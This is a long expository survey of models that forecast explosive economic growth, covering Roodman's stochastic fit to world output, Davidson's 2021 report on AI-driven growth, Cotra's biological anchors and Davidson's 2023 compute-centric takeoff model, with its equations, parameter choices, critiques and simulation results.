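Such a sensitive model is hard to fit to history, so Roodman replaced it with an equation for output alone, in which random shocks stand in for everything the equation omits. He thought one variable might be enough because, when the economy in the larger model explodes, all its inputs explode at the same moment and each increasingly follows the simple growth equation.

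His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The part multiplied by dt is the growth equation plus a constant rate of gain or loss, δ. The last part adds random shocks. Over any period, dW adds up to a random number with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A process that moves continuously but receives a random push at every instant is called a diffusion. Economists use diffusions to model share prices, and Roodman borrowed this one from finance.

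Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that he could solve the equation. Without shocks, and with δ at zero, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. With the shocks, Y^(−B) fluctuates as it falls, following a process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951. Feller's solution gives the exact probability distribution of output at every later date, including the probability that Y^(−B) has already reached zero. But this form makes B control the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, and Roodman warned that this could make the model's estimate of how random history is inaccurate.

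Kremer had used least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total squared error. Roodman thought this was inconsistent, because Kremer applied the same rule to the errors whether two dates were five years apart or ten. Suppose a plague shrinks the economy in the first five years. If B is positive, the smaller economy also grows more slowly in the next five, so the error after ten years isn't the sum of two separate five-year errors. Favorable shocks compound in the same way, which makes very high outcomes more common than least squares implies.

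A diffusion avoids the problem because it builds every interval from the same tiny steps. Roodman calculated the probability of each observation given the one before, then used maximum likelihood to find the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable. He compared this method with least squares on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. The least-squares estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood. Roodman acknowledged that theory guaranteed his method would do well here, since he had generated the histories with his own model.

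### A median explosion year of 2047

Roodman's output series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He fitted the model to four versions of the data.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
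| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Roodman mildly preferred the last version. It begins after the evolution of language, which probably changed how fast ideas could spread, and it leaves out year-to-year swings that might hide the long-run trend. The standard error of B is 0.05, so within this model B is clearly above zero. The 95% range for the explosion year is 2031 to 2063.

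Starting from 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, assuming the equation is exactly right and continues to hold. Across the four versions, this figure ranges from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³, so its exact size means very little.

The model also explains little of early history in the longest series. In 99 simulations starting a million years ago, only one economy took off. Either humanity was extremely lucky, or one equation can't describe both the long near-stasis and the later acceleration. Roodman thought the model was surely incomplete.

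Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could explain his result. Lowering all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty moved B to 0.49 and the median explosion year to 2050, while raising them gave 0.62 and 2043. To compare his data with Brad De Long's output series, he had to end his own series in 2000, which gave a median of 2031. Switching to De Long's series changed that date by nine years. Adding the 19 years of data after 2000 to Roodman's own series made the median 16 years later.

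The choice of variable matters far more. The same model gives a median explosion year of 2175 when fitted to population and 2028 when fitted to output per person. However, the fit to output per person also implies that a typical history starting in 10,000 BCE would have exploded by 6600 BCE. Roodman considered output the most suitable variable because people can reinvest output but not output per person.

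### How well the curve follows the last three centuries

If the model is correct, each observation should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the previous one, and high or low percentiles shouldn't cluster. Roodman's preferred fit passes a test of the first condition, though he noted that with only 35 observations the test may be too weak to detect a poor fit. The preferred fit fails a test of the second condition (p = 0.007).

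The clusters are easy to see in growth rates. The table compares the expected growth rate at the start of each period, calculated from Roodman's estimates, with average growth over the period.

| Period | Expected growth at start | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
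| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth during the industrial revolution was much faster than the model's curve, and recent growth has been much slower. By 2019 the expected rate was 7.1%, about twice the actual one. The 2047 date therefore depends on treating 7% as the economy's expected growth rate and the recent shortfall as chance, rather than on extending present growth.

The shocks are also too large for the modern economy. At the 2019 level of output, they have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points a year, so output should fall in roughly one year out of four. In Roodman's annual data, world output fell only once between 1950 and 2019, in 2009.

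Roodman took the model's infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He also thought the usual expectation of slow, steady growth deserved more doubt than it gets. The deterministic model supports that doubt better than the 2047 date does, because it shows that steady growth needs a special explanation.

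### Guesswork about the ancient world

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, posted three months after Roodman's paper, questioned whether anyone knows enough about early growth to fit such a curve. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman took his own figures for the period from the same book, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and quotes their joking admission that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

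Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data and found very little evidence that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before the industrial revolution. He thought a single jump in growth around that time fitted the evidence at least as well. Roodman didn't test this alternative. He showed that his model fits better than constant exponential growth throughout history, which doesn't rule out one or two jumps between long periods of steady growth, as in Hanson's growth modes.

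One commenter defended Roodman's model against a version with three exponential periods. The three-period model ought to fit better because it has more parameters, but it fits the data since 1500 very poorly, and Garfinkel considers only those data reliable. The commenter accepted that the figures for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to erase any evidence of acceleration between then and 1500. But the slow growth of that period was also one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, so discarding it weakens the case for both models.

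Roodman's check for errors in the ancient data doesn't address Garfinkel's concern that the pattern within the early figures is unknown. The check multiplies the figure for 10,000 BCE by 0.37 and the figure for the year 1 by 0.47, which tests whether the early figures are all too high or too low together. This changes total growth between the two dates by only 28%, in a period when estimated output grew 49-fold. The data establish that growth is far faster today than in antiquity, but they don't establish whether it sped up gradually or in jumps. Cold Takes also calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

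### Steady growth at the frontier

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. This is awkward for a theory of accelerating growth, because the data are among the best available and come from a country long close to the technological frontier.

Roodman replied that economists have no equally natural explanation for steady growth. The best candidate is a growing population, which supplies more researchers, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person hardly changed. He concluded that the steadiness could be a temporary break in acceleration or the start of a slowdown. That is fair, but steady growth could also continue without a good theory to explain it. If the break is temporary, the model doesn't indicate when it will end.

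The model assumes that the recent slowdown in growth will end immediately. Each shock is independent of all earlier ones, so even after decades of disappointing growth, the expected growth rate depends only on the current size of the economy. If growth has been slow for a lasting reason, such as falling birth rates, the model's projected date of 2047 is too early. The model failed the test for clustering, which suggests that the shocks do persist.

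Davidson, who wrote a Python version of Roodman's fitting code, was wary of using the fit to predict when AI would cause explosive growth. The feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, weakened once richer people began having fewer children. AI could restore the loop by doing the work that additional people would have done, but the timing would then depend on progress in AI, and data on world output since 10,000 BCE contain almost no information about that.

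### The 2026 posting and the change of question

In May 2026 Roodman posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv. The analysis appears unchanged since 2020. The document is still dated 15 June 2020, its data still end in 2019, and its values for B, the median year and the chance of no explosion from 2019 match those in his 2020 blog post. The framing did change, since Roodman's (2020) draft opens with the neglect of world output as a data series, while the posted version opens with the contrast between inside and outside views.

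The blog post puts the chance that world output never explodes, starting from 10,000 BCE, at 1 in 100 million, but the paper's table gives about 1 in 6 billion. The standard error printed below that entry is close to 1 in 100 million, so Roodman may have copied the wrong line.

Von Foerster and Kremer had each fitted a curve and extrapolated it. Roodman used a diffusion, so he could also estimate how widely histories with the same starting point and parameters would differ. In one set of twenty simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. He could also test how unusual the real history was. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations.

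## Davidson's report on explosive growth, 2021

Roodman fitted a curve to past output without including AI. In June 2021 his colleague Davidson published a report on whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100 if AI could replace human workers. That is about ten times the current rate, and output would double every 2.6 years. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated an 80% chance that AI would raise growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject such a high estimate.

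The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek had surveyed growth models that include AI in 2020. They grouped the models by whether AI enters the production of goods, individual tasks or research. Depending on the assumptions, growth could fall, rise to a new steady rate, accelerate forever or reach infinity at a finite date. They didn't estimate how likely each outcome was. Davidson concluded from the survey that growth accelerates in many of these models because capital becomes a better substitute for labour. He then compared this mechanism with the history of growth, answered objections to it and gave probabilities.

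### When output can buy labour

The argument starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

If people invest a fraction s of output and capital loses a constant fraction of itself every year, the growth rate of capital is

s·A·(L/K)^(1−α) − loss rate

When capital grows faster than labour, L/K falls and so does the growth rate. Davidson gives the example of making more and more laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another one.

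Growth economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable while extra food meant extra people, but it stopped being so in rich countries around 1880. Now suppose companies can buy robots that do any human job more cheaply. If they buy a fixed number of robots for each unit of other capital, L rises in proportion to K, and the production function becomes

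Y = c·A·K

where c is a constant. The growth rate of capital is now s·c·A minus the loss rate. It no longer falls as capital accumulates, and it rises whenever technology improves.

If technology improves at a fixed rate, growth speeds up forever but stays finite at every date. If robots also do the research, their growing numbers speed up technology too, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens even if ideas get much harder to find (φ = −2.1). Technology then eventually grows only about a quarter as fast as capital, but each improvement still raises capital's growth rate.

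The table shows annual output growth in three example economies. Each has a constant human population, a φ of −2.1, and technology that initially improves by 1% a year. Capital initially grows by 3% a year, because investment equals 8% of the capital stock and 5% wears out. In the first economy, people do all the work and research, and α is 0.4. In the other two, robots do both, and research effort rises in proportion to capital. Production in the last economy also needs land, which is in fixed supply and has an exponent of 0.1.

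| | People only | Robots | Robots and land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Year 20 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Year 40 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| Year 60 | 0.7% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Passes 30% | Never | Year 68 | Year 103 |

The first economy is semi-endogenous, so its growth fades. The second has the same φ but reaches infinity around year 83.

Land delays explosive growth by 35 years but doesn't prevent it. With land included, doubling capital raises output by only 87%, so technology has to improve fast enough to make up the difference. Technology improves fast enough in this example if land's exponent is below about 0.32. Land matters more if technology improves at a fixed 1% a year, because growth then rises to 10% and stays there. Hanson's main model has this structure, which is why it produces a single jump in growth.

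In these models, growth accelerates slowly at first. Davidson found that robots could take a few decades to raise growth to 30%, although he expected this to take only years in practice.

### Three accounts of growth

Davidson compared three accounts of past and future growth. In what he called the standard story, growth continues at about its recent rate or slows down. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, economists expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and none saw even a 10% chance of an average above 6%. Davidson found this the most compelling evidence against explosive growth. But the economists rated their own expertise at only six out of ten, and Christensen and colleagues had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century.

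Like Roodman, Davidson found steady growth surprisingly hard to explain. He put about 75% weight on semi-endogenous models, which attribute steady growth to a growing population. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow, and these models predict that growth in output per person would then slow too.

The case for explosive growth extrapolates the acceleration of the last 10,000 years, when the growth rate of world output rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. Roodman's model assumes that the recent shortfall in growth will end immediately, so Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual recent growth rate. Each time output doubles, the variant multiplies that rate by a change drawn at random from history, with more weight on recent changes. This delays the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2093, without any assumption about AI, and gives a 15%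 chance that it never happens.

Some evidence also supports the mechanism behind the explosive growth story, that more people produce more ideas. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, they ranked in the same order by level of technology as by initial population. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, but the regions also differed in many other ways.

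Davidson's third account, the ignorance story, is that nobody knows why growth sped up or why it then became steady, so nobody should rule out another acceleration. This is a good argument against assigning explosive growth a probability close to zero, but it doesn't justify any particular higher number.

### From growth models to a probability

Davidson's own estimate was about 30%. Most of it comes from multiplying three judgements:

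| Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a person can do remotely | 45% |
| Such AI would tend to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |

The product is 27%, and he added about one percentage point for explosive growth without such AI. He chose 2080 to leave two decades for growth to speed up. He thought a slowdown was the most likely outcome for the rest of the century. He gave about 40% to growth in output per person falling below 1.5% a year, 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 8% to a long period above 5% that never reaches 30%.

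These numbers are rough. Davidson wrote that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15% or 60%, and in the main report he claimed only that it was above 10%. The first judgement comes from forecasts of AI progress. The growth models support only the second, and he said he had done very little research on the third.

### Why the economy might not explode

One objection to predictions of explosive growth is that no large country has ever sustained growth much above 10% a year, even while catching up with richer ones. Davidson replied that the same reasoning would have led someone in 1750 to rule out modern growth rates. World growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few centuries at most to reach 3%.

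A more specific version of this objection appears in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth. One participant points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2% a year. Davidson replied that the tasks people still did had held back growth, which is also Aghion and colleagues' explanation. That fits the history, but it also means that AI needs to do far more than earlier technologies did to speed up growth.

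If explosive growth were close, there should also be early signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data up to 2014, looking at variables such as wages and capital's share of income. Five suggested that the economy wasn't moving towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested it would reach it around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not later in the century.

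Some tasks may resist automation permanently, for instance because people want human carers or priests. Output then has a ceiling, but even a hundredfold rise at 30% a year takes almost 18 years, which is long enough to meet Davidson's requirement that explosive growth last at least a decade. He also argued that if one group didn't share the preference for human workers, it could grow explosively and eventually account for most of the world economy. This assumes that other groups would let it.

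Growth can also keep accelerating without automation ever being complete. Machines could take over half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds of the rest in the second, three quarters in the third, and so on. By the end of each of those years they would do 50%, 83% and 96% of all tasks, and people would always have some left to do.

Diminishing returns to research are a more serious problem if AI automates research but people still make the goods. Aghion and colleagues showed that growth then accelerates only if φ is above zero, and Bloom's estimate is far below zero. Davidson's main reply was that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate goods production too, after which acceleration would no longer depend on φ. He also cited estimates of φ of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine learning software. If those technologies determine how cheaply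 companies can make more AI workers, the national average may be misleading.

Physical limits must eventually stop technology from improving, but if robots do all the work, growth can still be fast after that. In the robot economy without land, technology at four times its starting level gives capital a growth rate of 0.08 × 4 − 0.05, or 27% a year. Growth at that rate would continue until people ran out of materials, energy or space. Davidson also listed regulation, mining and slow physical experiments as possible bottlenecks. He thought people would have enormous incentives to remove them, and that a single country doing so would be enough. He acknowledged that this part of the case is mostly speculation on both sides.

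### What the growth economists thought

Open Philanthropy published several economists' reviews of the report, including Trammell's and Korinek's. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek reviewed an earlier draft and thought its most important contribution might be to make readers think explicitly about these questions. He also had concerns, and Davidson made substantial changes after reading reviews of his drafts.

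Benjamin Jones, who had worked with Aghion on the 2017 model of automation, reviewed the final version. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he called it balanced in its use of evidence and theory. But he and one other reviewer put the probability of explosive growth much lower than Davidson did. In a later online discussion, Davidson agreed that the gap was large and said he still disagreed with them.

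One reviewer objected that many of the models explain productivity, while the report is about output, and productivity can rise without output rising. If AI invented crops with ten times the yield, for example, people might grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. They could use the freed land and workers to produce something else, so this doesn't rule out explosive growth, but how much they produce depends on what they want as well as on what they can make. Another reviewer agreed that AI might cause explosive growth for a time but was less sure that it would last.

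Derick Almeida, Wim Naudé and Tiago Sequeira later reached a more sceptical result. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is an Economic Growth Explosion Imminent?* (2024), they used American data to simulate three ways AI could help research, and found explosive growth only for very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. Their models focus on how AI affects the production of ideas, whereas Davidson's argument is strongest when machines also produce goods, including more machines.

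### Which kinds of AI would be enough?

Davidson worked out the conditions for accelerating growth in many models. The next table summarises one family of these models, in which the result depends on where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one.

| Elasticity above one in | Growth keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Neither goods nor research | φ is above 1 |
| Research only | φ is above 0 |
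| Goods only | There is no fixed input such as land, or φ is above 1 |
| Both | Returns to capital are high enough. With a land exponent of 0.1 and φ = −2, they are |

If the elasticity is exactly one, the condition depends on capital's share of income. With φ at −2 and no fixed input, capital would have to receive more than 75% of income in both goods production and research. Its actual share was about 40%. Davidson didn't put much weight on this threshold because it disappears at any other elasticity.

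Davidson put more weight on models with many separate tasks, in which growth depends on how quickly machines take over new ones. His best guess was that explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology, though not necessarily AI that can replace people at everything.

Roodman had asked whether the long acceleration of output would continue. Davidson could accept that it had stopped in rich countries and ask what AI would have to do to restart it. Critics could then dispute specific assumptions, such as the elasticity of substitution between tasks or the value of φ in AI research. But his models had no equation for how quickly AI itself would improve. He took its arrival date from separate forecasts and assumed the speed at which it would automate tasks.

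## How the compute-centric takeoff model of 2023 works

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when advanced AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, defining transformative AI as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

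Cotra's anchors are comparisons with biology. By a common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Training a neural network of similar size probably takes far more. How much more depends partly on the "horizon length", roughly how long the network has to run before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra also considered the computation done by evolution, and gave a 10% chance that even this wouldn't be enough. Her median estimate of the computation needed was 10³⁵ FLOP.

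She then estimated when somebody could afford such a training run. In her forecast, spending on the largest run, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 28% a year, compounded continuously. Their combined growth rate of 84% makes the largest run ten times bigger every 2.7 years. The largest known run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so at that pace a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would come around 2051.

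The growth rates in Cotra's forecast don't depend on what AI can do. Even if AI were doing half of all AI research in 2040, algorithms would improve no faster.

Davidson's next model added this feedback. He posted a draft of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January 2023 and published it that June. Yudkowsky had already dismissed the biological comparisons as uninformative, but Davidson still based his endpoint on them.

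### Spending and research raise effective compute

According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's "Full Takeoff Model" and ran its simulations. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run:

E = S × H × D

S is the efficiency of software relative to 2020, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. If algorithms need half as much computation as in 2020 to reach the same result, S is 2.

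D is world spending on AI computation multiplied by the share that goes to the largest run. This share can rise quickly for only a short time. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* cites an estimate that the world's graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. If a single run can use at most 10% of that, the largest run of 2022 could have grown roughly a thousandfold without anyone making more chips. Davidson expected companies to use up much of this room for growth by 2030, leaving room for a further increase by a factor of 10 to 100.

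In the model, investment speeds up once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, the point at which companies and governments "wake up" to its economic potential. World spending on computation then grows by 22% a year. Davidson got this figure by averaging three rough comparisons: the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The share going to the largest training run also grows until it reaches its cap. Davidson says this share triples every year but gives a growth rate of 72%, which would only roughly double it.

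Research raises H and S. For both, the model uses a version of the idea production function:

growth rate of efficiency = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

Each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency r times. Davidson set r at 5.2 for hardware. Between 2006 and 2022, the computation a dollar bought on graphics chips grew by 28% a year while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4%, and the ratio of these rates is 5.2. Other periods gave values from 4.3 to 7.1. The model lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

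For software, Davidson set r at 1.25, on much weaker evidence. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 52% a year. Research input in computer vision, estimated from the number of people publishing papers, grew by about 20% a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 2.5. Davidson halved it because Cotra had argued that researchers would improve more slowly at something nobody had done before than at a benchmark with quick feedback.

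If each doubling of research input is equally productive at any scale (λ = 1), then r equals 1/(1 − φ). The two defaults correspond to a φ of 0.81 for hardware and 0.2 for software. In 2021 Davidson had cited a φ of 0.85 for machine learning software, which would make r about 6.7. The new software default is much more cautious, but it is still above 1, the threshold at which AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips would keep speeding up. His simulations varied r from 0.8 to 5.

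Before wake-up, human and other non-AI inputs to hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and human input to software research grows by about 20%. After wake-up, the rates rise to 17% for hardware and 25% for software. The 17% is similar to the growth of American civilian and defence research after the Second World War and of Nvidia's research budget since 2016. Davidson set the software rate above the recent 20% because demand would be higher.

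Faster growth in research spending takes a long time to speed up chip improvement, because r applies to cumulative spending. If the growth rate of annual hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year. Davidson worried that this made the model too conservative, since companies might respond to wake-up with a single large jump in spending.

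### How much more compute it takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks

The next part of the model converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a brain does or that someone could do remotely, including a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work within a year to use AI for it.

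In the default scenario, AI trained with 10³² effective FLOP can do 20% of tasks, and AI trained with 10³⁶ can do all of them. Davidson calls the latter AGI (artificial general intelligence), though it could be a collection of narrower systems. He got 10³⁶ by multiplying Cotra's median by ten, because AGI is a more demanding target than transformative AI. The ratio between the two requirements, here 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap.

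Nobody had measured this gap, so Davidson compared several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large. Two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them | About 100,000 |
| Language benchmarks | Extrapolated scores pass 90% on some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than on others, and real jobs vary more | About 100,000 |
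| Go | Four to nine doublings of training compute separate an intermediate amateur from the best player | 16 to 500, for one game |
| Brain size | People with 10% larger brains may have about 4.5 more IQ points. A model ten times as large might gain 110 points, and would need 100 times the training compute | About 100 |
| Horizon length | Some tasks may need training with a horizon of a month, and others only ten seconds | Above 100,000 |
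| Workplace practicalities | Companies may find it hard to automate part of a job until AI can do nearly all of it | Smaller |

The low estimates from brains and Go treat ability as a single scale, but AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, while somebody with an IQ of 45 can't. This unevenness is a good reason to expect a larger gap. But the GPT estimate depends on how different two earlier GPT models felt to the people using them, and the benchmarks weren't chosen to represent jobs. Davidson's figure of 10,000 is a judgement in the middle of this evidence, and he considered anything between 10 and 100,000,000 plausible.

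The training requirement also limits the gap. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, training AI to do 20% of tasks can't take 10,000 times less, because existing systems would then already be close to doing them. Davidson therefore lowers his guess for the gap to between 100 and 1,000.

Automating a task worldwide also takes enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. The supply of chips for this is rarely a constraint in the model. By the time somebody can train AGI with 10³⁶ FLOP, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of it. Davidson therefore lets developers use some spare computation to compensate for a smaller training run. OpenAI had found, for example, that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

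### Automation raises output and speeds up research

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* credits Aghion and colleagues' work on automation as one of the model's sources. The model has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each function combines many tasks that can only partly replace one another.

Let m be the share of tasks that AI does, C the amount of AI work and L the amount of human work, measured in the same units. Leaving equipment aside, total output Y is given by

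1/√Y = m^1.5/√C + (1 − m)^1.5/√L

The exponents come from Davidson's default value of ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. He based this value on evidence he called only weakly relevant.

If AI does half the tasks and matches what people produce per task, output doubles. As in Aghion and colleagues' model, more AI work raises output further only up to a ceiling, in this case eight times the original level. If AI does a fraction m of the tasks, automation multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − m) and at most 1/(1 − m)³.

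Output here can also mean research done per year, so automating half of research tasks would initially make research two to eight times as fast. The model assumes that research is slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of tasks across the economy, it may already be able to do 40% of tasks in hardware and software research.

The full model reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computers that run experiments serve as the equipment.

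Higher output then funds larger training runs. Spending on the largest run is a share of world output, so if economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in that spending also rises by four percentage points. AI speeds up research only in hardware and software. Technology in the rest of the economy improves at a rate the modeller sets, as in Hanson's main model. The model therefore omits one of the main feedback loops in Davidson's 2021 report, in which robots also improve technology in general.

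### One trip around the loop

Suppose that effective compute has just reached 10³² FLOP, that AI can do 20% of tasks, in research as elsewhere, and that each further tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points to both shares. Without AI's help, software would improve by 30% a year, hardware by 40%, and spending on the largest training run would grow by 20%. These round numbers are close to Davidson's for the period after the largest training run's share of computation has reached its cap. The three rates add up to 90%, so a tenfold rise in effective compute would take 2.6 years.

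1. With 20% of its tasks automated, research is between 1.25 and 1.95 times as fast. Taking 1.5, software improves by 45% a year and hardware by 60%. With spending growth of 20%, the total is 125%, and effective compute reaches 10³³ after 1.8 years.
2. AI can now do 40% of tasks.
3. Research is between 1.7 and 4.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Taking 3, software improves by 90% a year and hardware by 120%.
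4. With spending growth of 20%, the total is 230%. The next tenfold rise, to 10³⁴, takes one year.

Two corrections roughly cancel out. The first is that growth depends on this year's research relative to all past research. That cumulative total is now rising faster, so the benefit of tripling research partly fades, which adds about a month to the final step. The second correction shortens the step. As AI goes from performing 40% of tasks to 60%, people concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain, and output rises by at least half. If the training budget rises in proportion, effective compute reaches 10³⁴ after about eleven months.

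The last two factors of ten would come even faster, because research is at least 2.5 times as fast when AI does 60% of the tasks and at least five times as fast when it does 80%. By then, the assumed limits on equipment and experiments matter much more than they do in this example.

Once AI does all research tasks, better software directly increases the amount of research. In his longer report, Davidson estimated how long the first doubling of software efficiency would then take. He started with 20,000 researchers doubling efficiency every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and multiplied by 100 because the easier improvements would be gone. The resulting 4 million researcher-years would take 100 million AGIs about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month.

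If r is 1.25 and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, which corresponds to B = 0.2 in the growth equation. This acceleration lasts only until r falls below 1, and Davidson acknowledged that slow experiments or months-long training runs could slow it before then.

### What Davidson left out

The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, given two to five years for experts to experiment with it. In the model, better algorithms only reduce that amount. If AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, more computation might not help until somebody finds it, and the model can't represent such a delay.

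The model also leaves out data and the simulated environments in which AI can practise. Davidson thought the real takeoff could be slower or faster than the model predicts, depending on how quickly developers could produce more of both. He noted that the supply of high-quality data, unlike computation, wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

Capabilities in the model improve smoothly with effective compute. Davidson gave a probability of about 6% to a large jump near human level, equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress. Smooth progress can still be very fast, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

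In the simulations, companies start using AI as soon as it is good enough, and people whose tasks it takes over move to other work immediately. The growth rates for world output are therefore probably too high. In the example above, output rises by half in about a year, which would require nearly every industry to reorganise that quickly. Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production because they don't deal directly with the public and face fewer regulations.

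Wake-up is perhaps the model's least satisfactory simplification. Investment switches to a higher growth rate once AI reaches 6% of tasks, without anyone comparing costs with expected profits. Davidson himself called these assumptions "hacky". The model also converts extra spending directly into extra chips, although a sudden rise in demand would push up their price.

### From a date to a duration

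Cotra's forecast has a single threshold, so it gives a date. Davidson added a second threshold and asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He admitted that the starting point was fairly arbitrary. He chose 20% because AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that went to workers, so AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

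The duration of takeoff is roughly the effective FLOP gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, Davidson estimated a median of about three years.

A wider gap between the compute needed for AGI and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks can make takeoff longer but bring AGI sooner. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is a factor of 10,000, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. If the gap is a factor of a million, it can do them at 10³⁰ FLOP, so AI starts to speed up research earlier.

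## The 2023 model's results, interactive playground and reviews

Davidson's median of about three years comes from 10,000 simulations. The table gives how many years AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, if it gets there by 2100. In the first row, for example, a tenth of takeoffs last 0.8 years or less.

| Percentile | 10th | 20th | 50th | 80th | 90th |
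|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Tasks in software and hardware research | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
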